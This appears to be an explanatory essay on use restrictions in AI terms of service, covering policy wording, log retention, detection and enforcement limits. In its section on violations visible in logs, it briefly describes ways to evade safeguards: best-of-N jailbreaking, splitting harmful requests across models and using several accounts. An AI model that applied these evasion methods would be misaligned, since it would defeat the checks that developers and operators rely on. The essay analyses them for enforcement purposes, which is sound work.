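# Use restrictions in AI terms of service: detection, enforcement, audit and effect

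## What a use restriction in an AI contract is

Companies that make AI models sell access to them under contracts that limit what the customer may do. Each of these limits is a use restriction. They usually appear in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and becomes part of the contract. Some restrictions forbid a use outright, such as writing malware. Others allow a use under conditions. For example, a clinic may use a model to suggest a treatment only if a qualified person reviews the suggestion first.

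Websites, schools and employers had policies like these long before AI, and some public libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns on the library's 3D printer. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct categories of prohibited use. Anthropic's list covered 69 of them and OpenAI's 46, while the list from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered only six. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten their lists. The texts now in force are Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and, since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

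### The path of a request

A firm might sell bookkeeping software with a help assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's model. The firm is the operator, and a shop owner who uses the software is the end user. When the shop owner types a question about an invoice, it goes to the operator's server. The server adds instructions, such as to answer only questions about bookkeeping, and sends everything to the model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The model runs on the machines of its developer, Anthropic, or of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The answer comes back the same way.

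Each contract covers one link in this path. The shop owner has a contract with the bookkeeping firm, and the firm has one with the developer, the cloud provider or both. The shop owner usually has no contract with the developer. The API terms of xAI, which develops the Grok models, state that an operator may serve end users, but that this creates no direct contractual relationship between them and xAI. By contrast, someone who opens the Claude app directly contracts with Anthropic under its consumer terms and accepts the usage policy in the same step.

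Developers that have no direct contract with an operator's end users make the operator responsible for them. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the operator, as OpenAI's customer, is responsible for all activity under its account and must not permit end users to break OpenAI's policies. If an end user does, OpenAI may ask the operator to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the operator is slow. The operator must also cover OpenAI's costs when a third party sues over a use that broke the agreement. Anthropic addresses its policy to anyone who submits inputs, including end users of other firms' products, but the policy affects those users mainly through the operator's promise to Anthropic and any terms the operator has written.

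The contract incorporates the list by reference. In Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, one clause makes the usage policy part of the agreement. The same clause requires the customer to answer reasonable questions about its identity and its use of the service, and another lets Anthropic suspend access if it reasonably believes that a violation is occurring. The policy can also bind customers who get access through a cloud provider. Under the terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, the customer accepted Anthropic's policy and had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its own users followed it. Anthropic received figures on the volume of use but none of the content.

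Whoever holds the log, the stored record of requests and outputs, is the one who can look for violations. The holder depends on the access route and sometimes on the model. The arrangements below come from OpenAI's data guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Bedrock is the AWS service that hosts models from many developers.

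| Route | Who holds the log | What it contains by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Inputs and outputs, deleted within 30 days, or kept up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's hosted models on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days |
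| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Neither AWS nor Anthropic | Nothing |

In all five cases, every message crosses the operator's server, so the operator can keep its own record. On Bedrock, AWS copies each model into accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor logs, according to AWS's data protection guide. InfoQ (2026) reported an exception in June, when Anthropic was temporarily keeping Bedrock customers' Fable 5 traffic to detect misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. AWS now does the reviewing itself and passes no content on. Who processes the data can also vary within a single cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes a version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, where Anthropic processes the data,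 from one that Google manages, where Google does.

Some customers buy zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their requests and outputs after answering. Exceptions include content that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. OpenAI makes customers with this arrangement responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so the customer both holds the evidence and does the policing.

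A cloud provider has a harder job policing its customers than a developer does, because it offers models from several developers whose lists of prohibited uses differ. AWS may look for breaches of its own policy and of each developer's, email the customer for an explanation, and suspend access if none comes. Klyman compared the developers' lists category by category and found that Anthropic's agreed with each other developer's then on AWS in fewer than 60% of the categories. Klyman also found little evidence that cloud providers and similar platforms had built ways to enforce each list separately.

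Even a developer with a full log may be able to identify only the account that sent a request, not the individual user. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models, warns in its user-tracking guide that requests without a user identifier all reach the developer under one identity, so one person's violation can get the whole account blocked. OpenAI recommends that operators send an identifier for each end user but does not require it. Anthropic lets operators attach a profile to each request but, according to its *User Profiles*, does not verify the details they supply.

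### Contract, refusal, filter and law

Suppose another user of the bookkeeping assistant asks it for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user may face four different obstacles, which are easy to confuse.

A use restriction is a customer's promise not to use the AI in certain ways. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to create or distribute malware, but exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised. The promise gives the developer grounds to act against a customer once somebody notices a breach, but it does not prevent the breach by itself.

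The model may also decline to write the program, because its developer trained it to. Klyman classes this under model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does, whereas a usage policy governs what the user does. The two kinds of policy often stem from the same concerns. Meta said it trained Llama 2 to reduce risks such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, and Klyman notes that these match the uses forbidden in the model's licence. Developers also train for behaviour that no contract requires. For example, many train their models to be polite, but none of these developers bans customers for generating rude text.

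A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the request or the answer and can block it. It can stop ransomware that the model would have written, but also harmless work. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

The law also binds the user, whether or not a contract mentions it, and the state enforces it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes, among other things, sending code that intentionally damages someone else's computer without authorisation. Klyman found that more than 40 of the 127 categories concern potentially illegal content, including malware, and that all 30 policies forbid generating content that breaks the law.

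The four often give different results. If the user gets the model to write the ransomware and no filter catches it, both technical barriers have failed, but the user has still broken the contract. If the user never releases the program, the developer can close the account, while a prosecutor may have little basis for a case. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and find weak points, may meet a refusal and a block while breaching neither contract nor law (Anthropic runs a programme through which such people can apply for looser safeguards). Many restrictions also cover conduct that is ordinarily legal, such as Anthropic's ban on erotic chats and OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to train a substitute for them. No public authority enforces restrictions like these, so a breach is a matter between the parties.

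### From prior approval to monitoring

OpenAI once tried to decide which uses to allow before an application had any customers. In February 2021, in the oldest entry in its changelog, it clarified that it did not allow tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In March it added detailed requirements that it applied case by case. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its GPT-3 model that November but still reviewed applications before they went live. It also offered developers a free content filter and published a list of prohibited content, which included malware. It banned adult content too, even though some of it was acceptable, because its system could not yet reliably tell acceptable cases from harmful ones.

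OpenAI then quickly scaled back the review. In March 2022 it reorganised its rules into an "App Review". From 25 October, developers who complied with its policies no longer had to wait for an answer after submitting an app. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. A spokesperson later explained that reviewers had been approving the overwhelming majority of apps.

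Prior review and monitoring each miss some misuse. A reviewer learns what an operator says it will build, such as the bookkeeping firm's assistant, but not that a user will ask it for ransomware a year later. Monitoring can catch that user, but it is much worse at revealing what the operator does with an answer after receiving it, which a reviewer could at least have asked about. OpenAI still requires prior approval where it considers the stakes high or thinks it can see too little of the end user. Under its 2026 policy, national security and law enforcement uses need advance approval, as do services that give third parties direct access to its models.

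### How to describe a detection system

Monitoring starts from the log, which holds requests and outputs and can also hold account details and the model's tool actions, such as running a program or opening a web page. Nobody can read all of it, so developers run classifiers, programs that score text or behaviour for how likely it is to break a rule. AWS describes classifiers that assign each text a type of harm and a level of confidence. Someone has to choose the score at which the system flags a case, and lowering it catches more violations but also flags more permitted use.

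Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. If the system misses most requests for ransomware, recall is low. The false positive rate is the share of permitted uses, such as a student's question about how ransomware spreads, that the system flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises both recall and the false positive rate.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and it depends partly on how common violations are. When almost all use is legitimate, even a classifier that rarely errs can flag mostly innocent people, because there are so many more of them. A developer can estimate precision by having staff read the flagged cases. Recall, the share of real violations that get flagged, is harder to estimate because the missed violations are not among those cases. Someone has to plant test cases or read a sample of the unflagged traffic.

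The data a system stores limits the misuse it can recognise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction alone. An example would be a person who asks for ransomware in small, innocent-looking pieces.

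### When a restriction can reduce harm

A restriction can do some good without any detection. Klyman expects most users to keep to a policy despite gaps in enforcement, because they have no interest in making forbidden content, and expects companies to comply because they avoid legal risk. Against someone who wants to break the rule, more has to go right:

1. The contract defines the use well enough for people to tell a violation from permitted work.
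2. The use leaves a trace that someone with a reason to enforce the rule can read. A model that people download and run on their own machines leaves the developer none.
3. A classifier or a person recognises the trace. Ransomware looks like ransomware, but a ranking of job applicants looks the same whether or not a human reviewed it afterwards.
4. The developer, cloud provider or operator can connect the trace to the person or firm responsible.
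5. The sanction costs the violator something. Closing a free account that takes a minute to replace costs very little.
6. The violator cannot easily do the same thing through another account, product or model, a move known as displacement.

The order of the steps matters because a later step rarely makes up for a failure in an earlier one. Even a strict ban has no effect on a use that nobody detected. Companies hold most of the evidence on whether the steps work, and Klyman found that developers, who alone decide what counts as acceptable, rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. If someone independent of the developer audits that evidence, customers, regulators and the public can learn whether the conditions hold.

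## How developers write prohibited and high-risk uses

A contract has to separate forbidden uses from permitted ones before anyone can detect a breach. A clause can define a forbidden use by what the model produces, what the customer does, why the customer does it, whom it affects, or whether the customer took some precaution. The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI brought into force in November 2026 contain all five types of clause, and the table quotes one of each.

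| What the clause turns on | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content produced | "Depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts" | "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" |
| Act performed | "Circumvent a ban through the use of a different account" | "circumventing our safeguards" |
| Purpose | "Analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization" | "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" |
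| Person affected | "Facilitate the trafficking, sextortion, or any other form of exploitation of a minor" | "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors" |
| Condition | "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation" | "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" |

A reader can apply Anthropic's content clause from the output alone, because whether a text contains a sex scene doesn't depend on who asked for it. Purpose is harder to judge, because the same list of posts mocking a minister could serve a researcher or a government censor. The output also doesn't show whether a human reviewed it, since review happens later.

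Many clauses combine several tests. Anthropic forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so whether a system is allowed depends on both what it does and why. OpenAI makes the same exceptions but forbids inferring emotions only in workplaces and education. A shop that reads customers' moods from camera footage would break Anthropic's clause. It would not break OpenAI's emotion clause, but it might break OpenAI's separate ban on classifying people by biometric data.

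Anthropic also writes its prohibitions at greater length than OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted 15 sections of prohibitions in Anthropic's policy, whose PDF runs to 17 pages. OpenAI groups its prohibitions under five headings, and some are only three words long, such as "real money gambling". It is unclear whether that clause covers a casino that wants help with its payroll. Anthropic states that its rules do not exclude any industry as such, while OpenAI makes no similar statement.

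### Anthropic's high-risk rules

Anthropic allows some uses only under conditions. They apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in one of eleven areas:

| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights or a particular dispute; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment and doses; interpreting someone's symptoms or test results; mental health care |
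| Finance | Personal recommendations on particular investments; advice on someone's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Granting, refusing, sizing or closing a loan or credit line; credit scores used for such decisions |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim or a request for coverage, refusing renewal |
| Housing | Accepting, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
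| Employment | Ranking, rejecting or hiring applicants; promotion, shifts and pay; evaluating or dismissing workers |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams, except multiple-choice ones; professional licences; findings of academic misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Priority on a waiting list; starting, refusing or ending eligibility for care |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, their amount, and their suspension |
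| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Criminal justice is not on the list because Anthropic prohibits anyone from using Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone, even with a human reviewer.

In the eleven areas, the customer must have a qualified person review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out a decision based on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying work. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate. The customer must clearly tell the person who gets the advice, or whom the decision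 concerns, that AI helped produce it, but need not name Claude or Anthropic.

Separate conditions apply when Claude controls hardware that could injure someone and no human approves each command. Anthropic lists six kinds of physical action:

- moving through space that people share, as a delivery robot does
- applying force, as a press or a hoist does
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body, for instance by adjusting a drug dose
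- controlling safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- running industrial processes

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service drops. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must be built into the equipment itself or into a controller that does not depend on the model. If Claude sends a warehouse arm a command to swing faster than its limit, the controller must override it.

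The exclusions are nearly as detailed as the rules. Customers need no reviewer when Claude explains how a treatment or a law works without applying it to someone's circumstances, or helps a patient understand a diagnosis that a doctor has already given. The rules also exclude internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation, carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and business operations that do not concern a specific individual. For hardware, Anthropic exempts household devices whose worst failure is discomfort or inconvenience, machine code that a qualified person reviews before running it, software that only monitors equipment, and laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments.

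Where the law permits, the customer may also skip the human review when the recommendation is "wholly favorable" to the person and is to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit.

### OpenAI's high-stakes and licensed-advice rules

OpenAI covers similar ground in far fewer words. It forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions, including decisions, transactions and submissions, without human review. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects something important to a person, such as their safety, legal rights or access to essential services. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's list but add critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. They also include law enforcement, which OpenAI permits with its approval. OpenAI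 does not define "human review", set qualifications for the reviewer, specify when the review must happen, or require the customer to tell the person affected.

A second OpenAI clause forbids building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". It also bars customers from suggesting that the AI itself holds a professional credential. The clause's scope depends on local law, because advice that requires a licence in one state may not require one in another. Anthropic's medical rule applies wherever a tool interprets someone's symptoms, and local law affects only whether the reviewer needs a licence.

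### One benefit claim, three outcomes

Suppose a county builds a tool on Claude to decide claims for a monthly housing benefit. The tool reads the application, the payslips and the lease, and recommends an outcome. A claimant asks for $600 a month. The table also gives the rule that would apply if the county had used an OpenAI model instead.

| Recommended outcome | Under Anthropic's text | Under OpenAI's text |
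|---|---|---|
| $600, as requested | The county may pay without human review, if the law permits | Human review |
| $400 | A qualified person must review first | Human review |
| Refusal | A qualified person must review first | Human review |

Anthropic treats a partial approval like a refusal. It states that a reduced amount or a conditional approval is not wholly favourable, so an official would also have to review a $600 award that lapses unless the claimant sends more papers. The exception removes only the review requirement, so on a plain reading the county must still tell the claimant about the AI in all three cases.

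The rationale for the asymmetry is that a mistaken refusal can cause a family to lose its home, which is worse than the county losing money on a mistaken approval. The county could pay approved claims at once and send the rest to an official. However, a mistaken approval may not be favourable to a claimant whom the county later orders to repay $7,200. The exception is also hard to apply where the agency calculates the award and claimants do not request a sum, because it is unclear what amount the award should be compared with to decide whether it was reduced.

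The county might avoid the high-risk rules altogether, because Anthropic excludes cases in which the model applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgement about the individual. If everyone who earns less than $2,000 a month gets $600, and the model only compares two numbers, the county needs no reviewer even for a refusal. But the same claim may also require the model to decide whether a gift from an aunt counts as income, which takes judgement, so the rules apply again.

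OpenAI's text makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favor. If the benefit is an essential government service, as seems likely, a human has to review all three outcomes. But an official who skims a batch of decisions every Friday, after the money has gone out, could argue that this counts as human review. The county also need not tell claimants about the AI. Either company may also agree to different terms with a particular government customer.

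### What changed from the 2025 versions

Both companies describe most of their changes as clarifications. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes to its policy as a whole this way. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, reports that Anthropic says the duties for high-risk uses have not changed.

ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms, preserves Anthropic's earlier clause, which required disclosure when customers presented the model's outputs directly to individuals. An employer that ranked applicants with Claude and then sent its own rejection letters could have argued that it owed them no disclosure. Under the new text, it owes disclosure to anyone who is the subject of such a decision. The new text also drops a limit in Anthropic's *Usage policy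 update* (2025), which applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The "qualified professional" required as a reviewer in 2025 is now a "qualified person", which is arguably looser, but this person must review "meaningfully" and be able to change the result.

Anthropic also changed which uses count as high-risk. Rijo found that seven broad categories had become the eleven areas, and that Anthropic had dropped one, automatically generated content published for outside readers. A news site that publishes articles written by Claude therefore no longer needs a human reviewer under these rules. The conditions for physical equipment are new. Rijo also noticed that the paragraph on enforcement now lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it acted if it learned of one. But Anthropic also added two milder responses,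 a warning and a limit on use.

Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content twice. It once broadly banned campaign and lobbying content. In 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters, because users had complained that the broader ban blocked policy research and civic education. The 2026 version also drops the general ban on personalised voter targeting. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, even when they aren't deceptive.

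OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the new high-stakes wording a clarification too. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbade automating high-stakes "decisions" in listed areas. The new text covers "actions" and introduces the areas with "such as", so the list is no longer closed. The word "actions" matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that files someone's visa application arguably makes no decision, but its submission affects that person's rights.

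OpenAI narrowed its rule on licensed advice. The 2025 clause forbade providing tailored legal or medical advice without a professional's involvement. Read literally, it could have covered someone who used ChatGPT to advise a neighbour about a lease. The 2026 clause applies to people who build or offer AI tools.

### Hard words

Anthropic partly explains "meaningfully review" by requiring that the reviewer be qualified, act in time, be able to change the result and be accountable for it. Suppose an official with ten years' experience sees the word "refuse" and a one-line reason on a screen, and confirms 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. She meets all four requirements. Anthropic sets no minimum time, does not require her to open the payslips, and does not limit how many cases one person may handle. The only basis for objecting to her reviews is the word "meaningfully",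 which the policy does not define.

The word "recommendation" also leaves a gap, because Anthropic's high-risk rules exclude internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. Claude might summarise a forty-page file for the official and omit the letter that explains a missed deadline. If she then refuses the claim herself, the rules do not apply, although the summary may well have decided the case.

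Some exceptions are circular. Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data that someone collected earlier. It exempts journalism that is not used for the prohibited purposes. A reporter who traces a minister's undeclared trips through old flight records is doing journalism, but is also tracking a person without consent, which is a prohibited purpose. The text leaves unclear whether the exemption applies. Businesses face a more ordinary version of the problem. Cornelißen warns that a feature for analysing individual employees' messages now needs a basis in consent or law that satisfies the model's developer as well as the works council and data protection law.

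Vague clauses mainly burden people who want to comply. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) examined what the 2025 terms meant for academic research. Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions could cover sentiment analysis, a standard method for studying political attitudes. OpenAI's ban on classifying individuals by social behaviour or personal traits could cover much of computational social science. Psychologists who deceive participants in experiments risk breaking rules against deception. All of these clauses remain in some form in the November 2026 policies. The paper proposes a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

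Broad wording also has advantages. Klyman points out that catch-all bans, such as those on illegal content, cover risks the developer didn't list and change with the law. A precise rule can be easier to evade. For example, if Anthropic required two minutes of review per claim, a county could comply by making its officials wait two minutes.

### How other developers' lists compare

Klyman's 2024 survey shows how differently developers wrote their lists at the time. Klyman built the list of 127 categories by reading the 30 policies line by line, then checked each policy against the full list and counted a category only if the policy's language was nearly identical. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, and so did harassment or abuse. Privacy, discrimination and child harm each appeared in 21. Only eight policies restricted medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. Four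 explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies were not among those four, but both companies now ban such content.

These figures measure how explicit the policies were, not how strict they were. Nine of the 30 had no explicit clause on child harm, but all of them banned illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material. The strict matching also makes policies look more different than they are, because it can put two clauses with the same effect in different categories. The measure of agreement, however, makes policies with few prohibitions look more alike than they are, because it counts a category that both policies omit as agreement.

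Davidson and colleagues compared five developers' terms as they stood in November 2025. They split Anthropic's terms, the most detailed, into single clauses, checked the other four sets against them, and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms had at least one clause in all 15, OpenAI's in 13, Google's in 10, DeepSeek's in 8 and xAI's in 7. Only four categories appeared in all five sets: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

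The ranking partly reflects the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. A developer also gets the same credit for one vague sentence as for a page of detail. Google covered ten categories, with only a few specific clauses in each. It also spread its rules over several documents, so customers could struggle to tell which ones applied to Gemini.

The differences would have mattered to the county. In November 2025, xAI had a single clause on high-stakes automation, which listed credit, housing, employment and some other areas, followed by a catch-all for other important decisions about people. The catch-all would probably cover a benefit claim. Google also had high-stakes requirements. DeepSeek had none, although it restricted professional advice given without a professional's input.

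### Why the clauses exist

Developers may write these clauses to control what people do with their models, or to make customers answer for it.

Some clauses closely follow misuse that a developer has seen. Anthropic reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its existing rules against this were scattered over several sections, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. One clause in that section forbids seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with sites that pose as unrelated. A company that cared only about liability would hardly need such detail. The rules for physical equipment also look like attempts to prevent harm, because an independent speed limit on a robot arm protects a worker regardless of who would be liable for an injury. Anthropic's *Updating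 our Usage Policy* justifies the original high-risk rules on the grounds that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require expertise. This is the company's own account of its motives, so it is weaker evidence than the clauses.

Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility and liability from developers to users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to cover any claim against Meta that arises from their use of the model. Anthropic's current text holds the human reviewer responsible for the result and customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. An older version of its commercial terms left customers to judge where human review was appropriate. Klyman objects that the user is sometimes the wrong person to hold responsible, as when someone at risk of self-harm turns to a model for help.

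In Klyman's survey, developers of open-weight models prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, against 20 for developers of closed models. Open-weight developers can rarely enforce anything against individual users, so they may add prohibitions more readily. But the gap is weak evidence about motives, because many open developers copy standard licences with long lists of prohibited uses, and the survey left out developers with no policy.

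The way companies sell their products fits the second reading better. Davidson and colleagues note that in January 2026 Anthropic promoted Claude for healthcare work, including reviews of prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Anthropic's terms classed healthcare as high-risk, so the company was marketing a use for which the customer had to supply the main safeguard. That November, Anthropic exempted approvals of prior authorisation from human review.

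Regulation is another reason developers write these policies. Klyman reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies but does not require enforcement. China requires providers to act against illegal use and lists 31 risks that they must prohibit. DeepSeek and Baidu took some of their clauses, such as a ban on subverting state power, directly from the Chinese rules.

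A single clause can serve both control and liability, and the balance probably differs from clause to clause. A developer can look for malware it has banned, but when it requires human review, it sees the recommendation and not the official who confirms it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy requires the customer to keep a record of the review. The older Anthropic terms did require customers to answer reasonable questions about their compliance, but without a record the county could offer little beyond its word. The review rule therefore does more to assign blame for a bad refusal than to help Anthropic prevent one. It may still prevent some, because companies and public bodies are wary of blame. If the county's lawyers read that its reviewer remains responsible for every refusal, they have a reason to insist on a good reviewer, even if Anthropic never checks.

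## Which violations can be seen in logs and outputs

A violation is visible if the developer's records would differ from those of a permitted use. For example, if someone gets Claude to write a sex scene, the log contains the scene, which no permitted use would produce. But Anthropic cannot see when a county skips the human review of a refused benefit claim, because the county's requests look the same as those of a county that did the review.

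A violation can be visible in logs or outputs without being detected. For example, a sex scene in a log goes undetected if nobody reads the log. A developer can improve detection of visible violations with better classifiers or more reviewers, although both make errors. To detect a violation that isn't visible, the developer needs evidence from outside the logs and outputs.

### Four classes of violation

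The table sorts violations by where the difference lies, with one clause for each class from Anthropic's policy and one from OpenAI's.

| Where the difference lies | Anthropic forbids | OpenAI forbids |
|---|---|---|
| In a single output | Sexualising minors, even in fiction | Stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials |
| Only across many requests or accounts | Opening several accounts to avoid detection | Circumventing safeguards, for instance by trying hundreds of versions of a prompt |
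| In facts outside the log | Looking for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation | Automating high-stakes actions without human review |
| Where the developer has no log | Handing in AI-assisted work without permission or attribution | Supplying stored outputs later to train a substitute model |

A single output is enough to show a violation when the clause has no exceptions. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors covers fiction and role-play, so a reviewer doesn't need to know why the user wanted the text. Similarly, if an operator's chatbot tells a patient that it is a licensed therapist, a reviewer needs only that message to identify the breach.

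Other violations consist of requests that each look ordinary. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), this technique, espionage by states and extortion with stolen data are visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a thief using a bank's stolen login may send requests that would be normal for another customer, so the developer has to compare them with the bank's usual traffic. People can also split harmful work into innocent-looking parts, and if they spread the parts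 over several developers' models, no single log contains them all.

Some clauses depend on facts that the log does not record, such as consent, authorisation, a licence or human review. For example, OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. An advertising agency's request for a video of an actor looks the same whether or not the actor has signed a release. The log still shows which customers imitate actors or probe networks, so the developer knows whom to ask.

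A provider may not know about a violation when the forbidden act happens elsewhere. OpenAI's clause on training covers someone who collects answers through ordinary use and later supplies them to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. That training takes place on another company's machines, perhaps a year after the last request. The access route can also hide a violation from the provider. If a customer writes a sex scene with Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock, the breach would be obvious from the text, but neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps the text by default.

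### Two employers with the same log

A hotel and a gym are each hiring a receptionist, and the same 200 people apply to both. Both employers send Claude the same instructions, job description and CVs, and get the same ranking back. At the hotel, an experienced recruiter reads the applications, moves some people up, and tells all 200 that AI helped with the selection. At the gym, a script immediately emails rejections to the bottom 180 without mentioning AI.

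The hotel has met Anthropic's conditions for employment decisions, while the gym has broken the rules on both review and disclosure. On an OpenAI model, the gym would have broken the ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review. Yet no amount of reading the logs can tell the two apart:

1. A method that reads only the log bases its verdict on nothing but what the log contains.
2. The hotel's log and the gym's log contain the same things.
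3. So the method reaches the same verdict on the hotel and the gym.

The method must either clear both employers and miss the gym's violation, or flag both and wrongly accuse the hotel. A better classifier or a panel of employment lawyers reading every line wouldn't help, because the logs don't contain the deciding fact. If the method flagged 30% of such logs at random, careful employers would be as likely to be flagged as careless ones. Storing the logs for longer wouldn't help either, because each record was complete when the ranking left the server, before the recruiter had opened any CVs.

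The second premise needs some care because real employers never send identical requests. Their accounts, job descriptions and timing differ. But a difference helps the developer only if it correlates with whether a person reviews the rankings. If the developer found that large firms review rankings more often than small ones, it could flag small firms more, but this would be a guess based on size and unfair to any small hotel with a careful recruiter.

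### Evidence beyond the ranking

The argument applies only to methods that read the log, and only when the logs match. A developer could still detect a violation from a revealing difference between the logs or from evidence outside them.

Operators often send a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with each request. The gym might write in its prompt that software will email a rejection to everyone ranked below 20th. This would expose an operator who doesn't know the rule or doesn't care about it. An operator who wants to hide the violation can write that a recruiter checks every ranking. The gym might also have written this truthfully, then failed to update the prompt after the recruiter left.

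Follow-up requests can also help distinguish the two employers. If someone at the hotel asks why an applicant with ten years' experience was ranked 140th, a person is probably reading the results. The lack of such questions proves little, because a recruiter can review the CVs on paper without going back to Claude.

The developer could also ask for documents outside the log. The hotel might produce a record of who reviewed the ranking, when, and which applicants moved. The gym would have to forge one, which takes more effort than adding a sentence to a prompt, and the developer can compare the dates with its own log. If the record says the review ended before Claude produced the ranking, it is false. But a careful forger would get the dates right, and the hotel may have no record even if it did review the ranking, since neither usage policy requires it to keep one.

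A signed statement that a qualified person reviews every ranking adds the least information, because the gym can sign it too. It may still change what the gym does, since a manager who has to sign may first check whether the statement is true, and can hardly claim afterwards not to have known the rule. When OpenAI grants a customer an exception to its policy, it similarly considers the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply, and may require written terms.

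A site visit would reveal the most. An inspector could watch the recruiter work, ask how she decides, and search the employer's hiring software for rejections sent before anyone had opened the application. Only a visit gives much insight into whether the review is meaningful, but it covers a few days at one employer, and people take more care when an inspector is present. Neither usage policy provides for such visits.

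The developer also has to decide which employers to question or visit. If their logs look the same, it can pick at random or wait for a complaint. Rejected applicants are the most likely to complain, but the gym never told its applicants that it had used AI.

### Permitted work that looks prohibited

An innocent user can also look guilty because their logs match a violator's. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to break into its patient database while a thief is trying to do the same. Both may ask for code that exploits the same flaw. Anthropic permits the tester's work because the hospital owns the system and has authorised it. The authorisation is a letter in the tester's files, and pasting it into the conversation proves little because the thief can paste a forgery.

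The developer could help both or refuse both, but refusing would leave the hospital's flaw unfound. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program partly solves this problem. Testers apply for looser safeguards before they start, so the developer can gather some of the missing facts in advance. But approving a tester does not establish that the owner of every later target has agreed to the testing.

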